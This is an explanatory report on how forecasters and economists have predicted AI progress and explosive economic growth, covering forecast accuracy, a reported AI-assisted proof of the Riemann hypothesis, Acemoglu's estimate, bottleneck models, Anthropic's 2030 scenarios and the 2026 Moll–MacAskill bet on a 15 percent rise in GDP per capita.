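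Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

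The forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

The check also found that correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about risks up to 2100 were all close to zero. A reader therefore can't use the accuracy scores to decide whether the worried experts or the sceptical superforecasters are right about the rest of the century.

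### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize proof

After the tournament, the institute set up a standing panel that answers new questions about AI every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The panel expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts this time, but were slightly more cautious overall.

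In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 of the experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The forecasts for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts at 30 percent or below and another quarter at 81 percent or above.

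On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, verified it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis "the most classical and compelling" of the prize problems.

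The experts' forecast is still unresolved, however, because of how the institute worded the question. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Clay institute has said that computer checking alone does not meet its rules and that mathematicians must also understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). If a journal publishes the proof in 2027, the Clay institute could accept it in 2029. If acceptance takes more than seven years, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, the panel's question will resolve as "no" for 2030.

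In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute, put the chance for 2027 at only 2 percent because the two-year rule meant a qualifying solution would have had to appear before the end of 2025. Mayland gave 40 percent for 2030, far above the median, and 80 percent for 2040. The typical expert's 10 percent for 2027 makes little sense under the rules. Many experts probably overlooked them and answered the simpler question of whether AI would have produced a proof by then. If so, they gave a 10 percent chance to something that happened a year before the deadline.

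If something people thought 10 percent likely happens, that isn't strong evidence of bad judgement, since such events should happen one time in ten. The reasons people gave are easier to assess. Many doubters wrote that Millennium problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that current kinds of AI could not supply. They were wrong about that, whatever the Clay institute decides. Other doubters relied on the prize rules, and their argument still holds. More optimistic panellists cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away.

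Other forecasters were also surprised. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, although only 17 people had answered and the question required the AI to work independently. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

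The panel has been raising its expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026. It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, compared with the 1.5 hours AI had reached when the survey began. An Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, so most of the progress they expected for the year happened within three weeks.

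### What the misses imply for growth

None of these results directly concerns explosive growth. Whether they should change a growth forecast depends on how much that forecast relied on doubts about what AI would be able to do.

Much of superforecasters' doubt about very rapid economic growth seems to have come from doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The survey in which they gave a 3.75 percent chance of a year of growth above 15 percent also asked about AGI, defined as AI that can cheaply and fully replace human labour or that transforms the economy as profoundly. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13 percent. If such growth requires AGI, their forecasts imply that it had about a 29 percent chance of following from AGI (3.75 divided by 13). By spring 2026 the panel's experts gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists,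 with three quarters of that chance, or about 60 percent, falling before 2065. Combining the 60 percent with the 29 percent gives about a 17 percent chance of a year of 15 percent growth, more than four times the earlier figure.

That calculation is rough and probably overstates the change. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work, which is easier to reach than replacing all labour, so explosive growth is less likely to follow from it. Halving the 29 percent would still leave a chance of about 9 percent. The figures also come from different groups, and the medians of two answers need not be consistent with each other.

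Someone could accept that AI has improved much faster than expected without changing their growth forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. They disagree about when AI will match people at most work, largely because Erdil thinks benchmark scores are a weaker guide to this than Lifland does. Someone who shares Erdil's view never saw mathematics tests as the obstacle to rapid growth, so a high score on one removes little of their doubt.

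The green technology questions give this position some support. The forecasters who were too cautious about software were too hopeful about equipment that companies have to build, finance and run at a profit. An economy growing 15 percent a year would need a great deal of both software and equipment. But two results are a small sample, and forecasters underestimated solar power, which is also equipment, for twenty years.

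Mayland compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. To forecast driverless cars' share of American ride-hailing trips, Mayland doubled the 2024 figure of 0.27 percent every year, which gave 2.2 percent for 2027 and about 17 percent for 2030. The median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027. This forecast is more closely related to economic growth than one about a mathematics test, because it concerns what people buy. The 2027 figure will show whether assuming annual doubling was too cautious here as well.

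Superforecasters who give explosive growth a few percent chance are in the same position as the nuclear specialists of 1997. Their scores will improve with every year of ordinary growth, whether or not their probability was reasonable, and a single year of 15 percent growth would make them look much worse than the AI experts. More informative questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030, including how many people in rich countries are in the labour force and how much of American GDP comes from software and information services.

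## What AI leaders and economists forecast for growth

Several people who build AI expect the fast growth that superforecasters gave only a few percent chance in 2022. Most economists who have published an estimate expect AI to add about a percentage point or less to annual growth. The two groups rarely forecast the same quantity, and some of the most striking figures depend on conditions that headlines leave out.

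### The fast-growth claims

Moll and Imas collected three of the best-known claims from people in the industry, and Reuters reported a fourth in *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026).

| Date | Who | Wording | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher | "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond" | 30% or more | The decade ahead |
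| February 2026 | Dario Amodei | AI could push growth to "something like 10-15 percent per year" (Moll and Imas's paraphrase) | 10–15% | None in the paraphrase |
| August 2026 | Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, endorsed by Elon Musk | "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s" | 100%, as Moll and Imas read it | The 2030s |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | A $44 trillion US economy "sounds very outlandish" but follows if AI keeps improving | Nearly 10% | To 2030 |

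Amodei gave Patel a wider range, 10 to 20 percent, in the same month. Both he and Aschenbrenner speak of what AI "could" do, and someone can truthfully say that AI could bring 30 percent growth while giving it a one-in-twenty chance.

Douglas's wording is even more ambiguous. Moll and Imas take it to mean that the economy doubles every year, but "economic doublings" could also describe an economy that doubled two or three times in the 2030s, which would be growth of about 15 or 23 percent a year, respectively.

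Clark's figure is the most precise and the most clearly conditional. The US economy now produces just over $30 trillion a year, so reaching $44 trillion in four years would take growth of nearly 10 percent a year. The figure matches the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic economists published in September 2026. The economists wrote that the scenarios "are not predictions" and gave them no probabilities. A month later, Reuters described the company's model as "forecasting" that AI could expand the economy to $44 trillion.

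### The economists' estimates

Most economists estimate how much AI will add to growth, so comparing their figures with Amodei's requires adding trend growth of about 2 percent. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates, including these six.

| Date | Who | Estimate | Measure | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Goldman Sachs | Just under 1.5 points a year | US labour productivity | Ten years, starting after widespread adoption |
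| March 2024 | Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh | Growth of about 18% a year | Output | If AI can do all work within 20 years |
| April 2024 | Daron Acemoglu | At most 0.71% in total | US TFP | Ten years |
| March 2025 | Ege Erdil and others, GATE model | Growth of 30% a year | World output | By 2035, on the model's default settings |
| June 2025 | OECD | 0.4–1.3 points a year | Labour productivity in countries such as the US and Britain | Ten years |
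| September 2025 | Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% in total | US productivity and GDP | By 2035, leaving out new products |

Two of the six forecasts are far higher than the rest, and both describe what happens if AI takes over most or all human work. Erdil has said he does not personally expect the US economy to grow 30 percent a year over the next ten years, although his team's model produces that figure for the world.

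The forecasts differ partly because they use different measures. An earlier OECD study estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth, and the same forecast implies 0.4 to 0.9 points for labour productivity. Labour productivity rises more because better technology also prompts companies to invest.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2024, based his estimate on Hulten's theorem. Under this rule, if a task accounts for 1 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.1 percent. To apply the rule to AI, he needed the share of costs that AI would affect and the size of the saving.

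He took 20 percent as the share of American work tasks that AI could help with, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. On those tasks he assumed that companies would save 27 percent of their labour costs. Labour costs are only part of all costs, so the last step is to multiply by labour's share, which his total implies is about 57 percent:

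0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071, or 0.71 percent

Workers receive about $570 of every $1,000 of output. Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about $26 of that and save about $7, a gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. He then lowered the total to 0.53 percent because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn.

AI progress since 2024 has put three of the four inputs in doubt. The 20 percent figure comes from a 2023 estimate, when the best models could not do the multi-hour software tasks that AI completes now. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

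The 23 percent is the weakest input because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often has to pay for a custom system before it saves any money. A language model rented by the word has much lower starting costs. The Penn Wharton economists and a team at the International Monetary Fund used the same 23 percent, so their low estimates are less independent of Acemoglu's than they look.

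The 27 percent saving may also be too low. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American adults for Anthropic, found that 26 percent of those who use AI at work say it cuts the time for a task by at least 75 percent. But these are people's own estimates for tasks that suit AI, so they are weak evidence of the average saving.

Evidence on adoption favours Acemoglu. The economist Nick Bloom and co-authors surveyed 6,000 executives about AI, according to Princeton (2026). About 70 percent of firms used it, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. They reported little effect on productivity over the previous three years but expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three. The table shows how much Acemoglu's result would change with larger inputs.

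| Tasks exposed | Profitable to automate | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 40% | 46% | 54% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 80% | 75% | 21% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 4.6% |

Doubling all three inputs multiplies the result by eight, making it about the size of a good productivity boom. The share of the economy affected also matters. In 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, close to Acemoglu's 27 percent, but they applied this to 60 percent of the economy and got a gain of 18 percent.

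In the last row, machines do every job at no cost, which is impossible, yet growth still falls well short of what Amodei describes. Adding the extra investment that usually follows a gain in TFP brings it to about 6 percent a year, or about 8 percent with the existing trend. So Acemoglu's method can't produce a forecast of 10 percent growth with any inputs. People who expect explosive growth are using a different theory, since his method measures savings on work that people already do and relies on Hulten's theorem, which is accurate only for small changes.

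### How automation could make growth explosive

In an ordinary economy, investment has diminishing returns because the number of workers grows slowly. A second lathe adds little if the workshop has only one machinist. If machines can also do the machinist's job, doubling the machines doubles the output, and the owners can use the extra output to build more machines. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the main lesson of the research on explosive growth is that people can build up AI labour much faster than a human population can grow.

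If machines did all the work, a short formula would give the growth rate:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year

Suppose that each year, $100 of computers and robots produces $50 of output and 10 percent of the machines wear out. If people reinvest 40 percent of output, the economy grows 10 percent a year (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1). If the same machines produce $100 a year, it grows 30 percent. But if the machines produce $50 and people reinvest only 20 percent, the economy doesn't grow. Full automation therefore makes explosive growth possible, but whether it happens depends on how much the machines produce relative to their cost and how much of the output people reinvest.

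Automated research could raise the first of those numbers. AI systems that do research can design better chips, robots and AI, so each dollar of machines produces more. The larger economy can then pay for more research. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) list this return of "increasing returns to scale" as one of three drivers of explosive growth, along with the rapid expansion of the AI workforce and the jump in output from automating many tasks within a few years. They examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most unlikely to be decisive, but they still thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. Karger and colleagues report that the two put the odds at roughly 50 percent by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

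Research has been getting harder, which seems to count against this loop. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes economists who estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. But the same estimate implies that automating research could matter a great deal, because the theory behind it makes growth from new ideas proportional to the growth of research effort. If AI let research effort double every year instead of every 13 years, growth would eventually be about 13 times as fast, or roughly 26 percent a year rather than 2 percent.

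That calculation assumes that AI can do all of the research. If scientists still have to grow cells, run clinical trials or build prototypes, the extra AI researchers will wait for results. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, included this limit in the model behind Clark's figure. Even in their extreme scenario, automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030. They consider this a lower bound because they left out some of the ways research and automation can speed each other up. Four years is also a short time for new ideas to spread.

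### The bottleneck argument

The economist Charles Jones, who worked on the Anthropic scenarios, accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very quickly but expects only a modest effect on economic growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The reason is that production, in research and elsewhere, needs many different tasks, and the ones machines can't do limit total output. For example, a hospital would still need nurses even if its paperwork were instant and free.

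How strongly they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is below 1, tasks depend on each other. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and report that Jones and Christopher Tonetti assumed a lower value in a 2026 paper.

Suppose AI does half of all the work in an economy, *m* times as productively as people did, and the remaining workers move to the other half. Output rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/√*m*)² times its old level if the elasticity is 0.5, and to √*m* times if it is 1.

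| Productivity on the automated half | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times as high | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times as high | 3.8 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 4 times | Unlimited |

With the lower elasticity, output never exceeds four times its starting level, however good AI becomes at its half of the work. This is because the products of the automated half take up a smaller share of spending as they get cheaper. When that half becomes 100 times as productive, their share of all spending falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent, so further improvements affect only a small part of the economy.

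Jones and others have good reason to think the elasticity is low, but Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that range from below 1 to above 1. Even if output has a ceiling, it can grow quickly until it gets there. An economy that reached four times its size in 15 years would grow nearly 10 percent a year, and one that took 30 years would grow 4.7 percent. The ceiling also rises quickly as people automate more. If machines could do 90 percent of the work, it would be 100 times the starting level. The argument is therefore strong against AI that can only do office work, and much weaker against AI combined with capable robots.

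### Five assumptions that must all hold

Moll and Imas start from the same theory and agree that it allows explosive growth. They say an ordinary textbook model produces explosive growth in the short term once machines can replace labour and the modeller chooses some innocuous-looking numbers. But they object that such models rest on five assumptions, and that the real world is unlikely to satisfy all five within 10 to 15 years.

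The first condition is that automation happens quickly across the whole economy, not only in software and offices. People must also keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than turning to things that stay scarce, such as land, messy jobs that machines handle badly, or services where customers want a human. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and companies have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. Finally, AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technology improves explosively.

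The five assumptions aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate most research would also make fast automation elsewhere more likely. The chance that all five hold should therefore be higher than the product of their separate probabilities, which would be about 8 percent if each had a 60 percent chance.

The fifth assumption may not be necessary. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 with almost no help from automated research, because AI takes over so much existing work in so few years. That growth would probably fade once companies had automated what they could, so automated research matters more for sustaining a boom than for starting one. Amodei's 10 to 15 percent growth would need the fifth assumption if he means several decades, but perhaps not if he means a few years.

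Moll and Imas also suggest that AI insiders might expect too much because they may be extrapolating from their own surroundings or may want fast growth to be true. Sacher and colleagues' survey fits the first explanation. Among Anthropic staff, 59 percent said that AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of American adults who use AI at work. Writing software is one of the things AI does best, so the staff could be right about their own work but wrong about work in a hospital. They could also be using tools that everyone else will have later.

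Moll and Imas's baseline is growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, which they say is not a forecast. That is still higher than most estimates economists have published. Moll has also bet against a growth explosion by 2033.

### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and AI policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median forecast for annual US growth by 2030 was 2.5 percent in every group, including the employees of AI companies. Amodei's view is therefore unusual even in the AI industry.

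Karger and colleagues described three possible levels of AI capability in 2030 and asked the economists how likely each was. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent, so they were not assuming that AI would stall. In the moderate case, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

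Each participant then forecast growth for each case.

| Group | Condition | Year | Annual US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every group (median) | None | 2030 | 2.5% |
| Economists (median) | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 2050 | 3.5% |
| Economists (80% range) | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 2050 | 1.0–7.0% |
| Experts together | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 2050 | About 4% |

Growing 3.5 percent a year instead of 2.5 would make the US economy about 25 percent larger in 2050. The last ten-year period of growth that fast was 1992 to 2001. Based on these answers, a typical economist thinks growth above 7 percent has about a one-in-ten chance even if AI progress is rapid. Multiplying that by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives about a 1.4 percent chance of both. The overall chance of growth above 7 percent would be a little higher, because AI could also reach that level of progress after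 2030.

The economists' reasons were mostly about delay. Some pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had ever sustained it.

These are good reasons to expect slow growth in 2030, but weaker ones for 2050. By then, companies would have had 20 years to adopt machines that already matched people at most tasks and cost no more. The bottleneck argument is also much weaker in that case, since little work would remain that only people could do. Precedent is a limited guide too, because no country has ever had machines that could replace most of its workers. Some economists may have expected a burst of growth in the 2030s that would be over by 2050.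 Others may have found the scenario hard to imagine and given a number that felt large but familiar.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues asked about both and found that most of the long-run disagreement among experts comes from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Two economists who both expect rapid progress may still be several percentage points apart on growth. Disagreement was also greater within each group than between groups.

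A survey by Sacher and colleagues suggests, by contrast, that Anthropic staff and the American public disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do. In the survey, 91 percent of the staff and 39 percent of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Yet both groups linked capability to consequences in much the same way, with people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expecting higher unemployment.

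Both surveys may be right, because they compared different people and asked about different effects. If so, a better record of predicting AI capabilities helps settle the dispute between AI company staff and the public, but does much less to settle the one among economists. Company leaders have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters have. That is a reason to believe them about what AI will do in 2028, but only a weak reason to believe their growth figures.

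### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, tried to connect the two questions with a model that turns assumptions about AI into figures for output, pay and unemployment. Users choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely companies use it, how much it saves on each task, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks it creates. The results below combine the model's figures with those in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

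| United States in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| GDP compared with a world without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Annual growth | Less than half a point faster | About twice the normal rate | 15% |
| Unemployment | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |
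| Workers' share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, and the substantial one is close to Goldman Sachs's 2023 figure. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly always without a person involved, and creates almost no new cognitive tasks for people. Anthropic says this would probably require AI systems that build better versions of themselves. The scenarios barely differ through 2027, so current data can't show which one the country is in. Korinek and colleagues likewise say that weak effects on the labour market so far could mean that AI's impact will stay small, or that a much larger change has only begun.

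They left out robots, financial crises and recessions. They also left out the possibility that people who lose their jobs will cut their spending, which bears on Moll and Imas's third assumption. In the extreme scenario, GDP is about $11 trillion higher than without AI, but workers' total income is almost the same, at about $20 trillion. Nearly all of the extra income goes to the owners of capital. The model assumes that they spend or invest it, which they would have to do for the output to be sold.

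Acemoglu, Moll and more than a dozen other economists commented on a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible, and more than one said the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technical progress.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it, then ran the median answers through the model. The result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8 to 10 percent higher in 2030 than without AI, or roughly two percentage points of extra growth a year for four years. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth rate, the median answer was 2.5 percent.

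The samples and dates differ, but this is a big gap for one country's public. Perhaps people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, just as Moll and Imas suspect they don't work out what growth rates imply. Or the model may overstate how easily capability becomes output, because people who expect AI to be able to do a task may also expect employers to adopt it slowly. Korinek and colleagues asked about adoption, which makes the second explanation less likely, but people have little experience estimating how fast an entire economy takes up a technology.

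### How different 2030 will look

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public how different the world would be at the end of 2030. Pethokoukis (2026) reported that October in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* that about 80 percent of each group thought it would look a lot like 2026. AI experts and the public agreed on this even though Anthropic staff and the public were far apart on AI's abilities.

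EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) points out that the question was about how the world would look, not how fast GDP would grow. Anthropic's substantial scenario would probably count as "a lot like 2026", because few people would notice in daily life that the economy was 8 percent larger, and unemployment of 4.6 percent is ordinary. The extreme scenario would not, because unemployment of nearly 12 percent would be higher than at the worst point of the recession that began in 2007.

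## The 2026 bets on explosive AI growth

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" over the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has bet on a weaker version of that claim. He proposed the bet on the social network X on 14 August 2026. MacAskill replied with terms the same day, and five people had agreed by 16 August. The side expecting fast growth wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per capita is at least 15 percent above the peak it had reached a year earlier.

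*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* lists three separate bets. MacAskill risks $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, and Tom Cohen each risk $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. In total, $60,000 is bet on fast growth and $240,000 against it. The sums may have grown since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) relays a summary by the economist Arnold Kling in which Moll stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, which are the same odds. In Kling's summary, Dwarkesh Patel has joined MacAskill, and the economist Robin Hanson has taken Moll's side.

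### What each clause prevents

Under the peak rule, the parties compare each quarter with the highest quarter on record as of a year earlier, so that a recovery doesn't count as a boom. If output fell 15 percent and fully recovered within a year, the rebound alone would be a rise of about 18 percent. According to The Dangerous Economist's *Per Capita Real GDP in The U.S., 1929-2020* (2021), output per person rose 34 percent from 1933 to 1936 but was still about 5 percent below its 1929 level.

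The one-year gap also means that a single quarter of very fast growth isn't enough. News reports give quarterly growth at an annual rate, so a headline of "15 percent growth" means output rose about 3.6 percent in three months. The fast-growth side needs roughly four such quarters in a row.

MacAskill asked for the clause that only human beings count in the population. If statisticians counted AI systems as people, GDP per capita could fall while every human got richer. If output rose 20 percent in a year and the official population rose 10 percent because it included AI systems, output per head would rise only 9 percent, and the fast-growth side would lose despite the boom.

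Naming one official series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's real GDP per capita, prevents arguments about how to measure growth. Free AI services that GDP leaves out don't count, so MacAskill's side could lose even if those services made people much better off.

The bet settles as soon as any official release shows a qualifying quarter, but if the rise is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the Bureau's third estimate. Later revisions can't reopen a settled bet. On a literal reading, this helps the fast-growth side a little, because they win if a revision lifts an old quarter well above 15 percent, and they keep the win if a quarter is revised down after settlement. If the Bureau stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter decides.

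The stakes are adjusted for inflation from August 2026, so Moll's $40,000 would become about $49,800 if consumer prices rose 3 percent a year until early 2034.

The terms do not require AI to cause the growth, and they have no exception for war, which is the only thing that has made the American economy grow this fast since official annual figures began in 1929.

### The war years

The table divides total output, from FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, by population. The last column uses an older edition of the official accounts, in 1996 dollars.

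| Year | Growth in total real GDP | Growth in real GDP per person | Growth per person, older edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 8.8% | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| 1941 | 17.7% | 16.6% | 16.0% |
| 1942 | 18.9% | 17.6% | 17.1% |
| 1943 | 17.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |

Both 1941 and 1942 would have clearly met the threshold. The peak rule would not have mattered, because output per person had already passed its 1929 level in 1939. The year 1943 is a close call in both editions, and a half-point revision is enough to move it across the line. The bet's test is slightly easier to meet than the annual figures suggest, because in any year at least one quarter must have risen by as much as the year as a whole.

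These years also show that meeting the criterion need not make households richer. Output per person rose 56 percent between 1940 and 1943, but consumer spending per person rose only about 4 percent after inflation, because the extra output was mostly ships, aircraft and other war goods. A rush to build data centres, chip factories and power stations could have a similar effect, so the fast-growth side could win before ordinary people had much more to spend.

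No quarter since 1947, when the official quarterly figures begin, would have won the bet. The fastest four-quarter rise in total output was about 13.4 percent, in the year to the end of 1950, as the United States rearmed for the Korean War. But output per person was then only about 8 percent above its earlier peak, because the population had grown and part of the rise was a recovery from the 1949 recession. In spring 2021, output per person was about 12 percent higher than a year before, when much of the country was under lockdown, but only about 2 percent above its pre-pandemic level.

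Recent growth is far below the threshold. FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita*, the series that will be used to settle the bet, rose 1.8 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the first release.

### What odds of four to one imply

A bet is fair when the expected gain equals the expected loss. Let *p* be the chance of a qualifying quarter. Each dollar on the fast-growth side wins $4 with probability *p* and loses $1 with probability 1 − *p*, so the bet is fair when

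4*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/5, or 20 percent

Spread evenly over the seven and a half years, that is about a 3 percent chance a year. The total is more than five times the 3.75 percent chance that superforecasters gave in 2022 to the world economy growing 15 percent in a single year by 2070.

MacAskill's side presumably puts the chance of explosive growth above the 20 percent implied by the bet's odds, and Moll's side puts it below, but the terms don't show by how much. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sides with Moll but considers both sides sincere.

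### Why the odds can misstate belief

The calculation above treats a dollar as equally valuable whoever wins, but the fast-growth side collects only if the country has become much richer. An extra $40,000 matters less to someone with a high income than to someone with a modest one. If a dollar after a boom is worth *v* times as much to a bettor as a dollar without one, the break-even chance becomes

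*p* = 1 / (1 + 4*v*)

This is the probability of fast growth above which someone should bet on it and below which they should bet against it. The table uses the common simplification that a dollar's value to a person is inversely proportional to their income.

| Bettor's income after the boom, compared with no boom | Value of a dollar (*v*) | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 2 | 11% |
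| The same | 1 | 20% |
| 15 percent higher | 0.87 | 22% |
| Twice as high | 0.5 | 33% |
| Ten times as high | 0.1 | 71% |

The distortion is fairly small if the boom has only just begun, because the bet settles after the first year of 15 percent growth, but it is large for someone who expects many more such years to follow. Elon Musk has gone further and forecast that money won't matter by 2036. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla agreed, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Someone who believed Musk's forecast literally would have little reason to stake money on it, at any odds, unless the winnings arrived well before 2036.

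The effect can also run the other way, as the first row shows. Many workers could lose income in an AI boom. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. To insure against losing their job, a translator or programmer could sensibly bet on explosive growth even if they thought it had only a 15 percent chance.

MacAskill also has reason to value the winnings differently, because if he wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or on reducing existential risk. The money might be very useful to such a charity in the middle of a growth explosion, or it might arrive too late to change anything.

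Payment could be more than seven years away, and no third party is holding the stakes. The bet is, in the agreement's words, "an honor commitment backed by reputation". The fast-growth side has more to lose from non-payment, because its opponents would owe four times as much. If MacAskill thought there was a 10 percent chance that Moll would not pay, the chance of fast growth he would need to break even would rise from 20 to about 22 percent.

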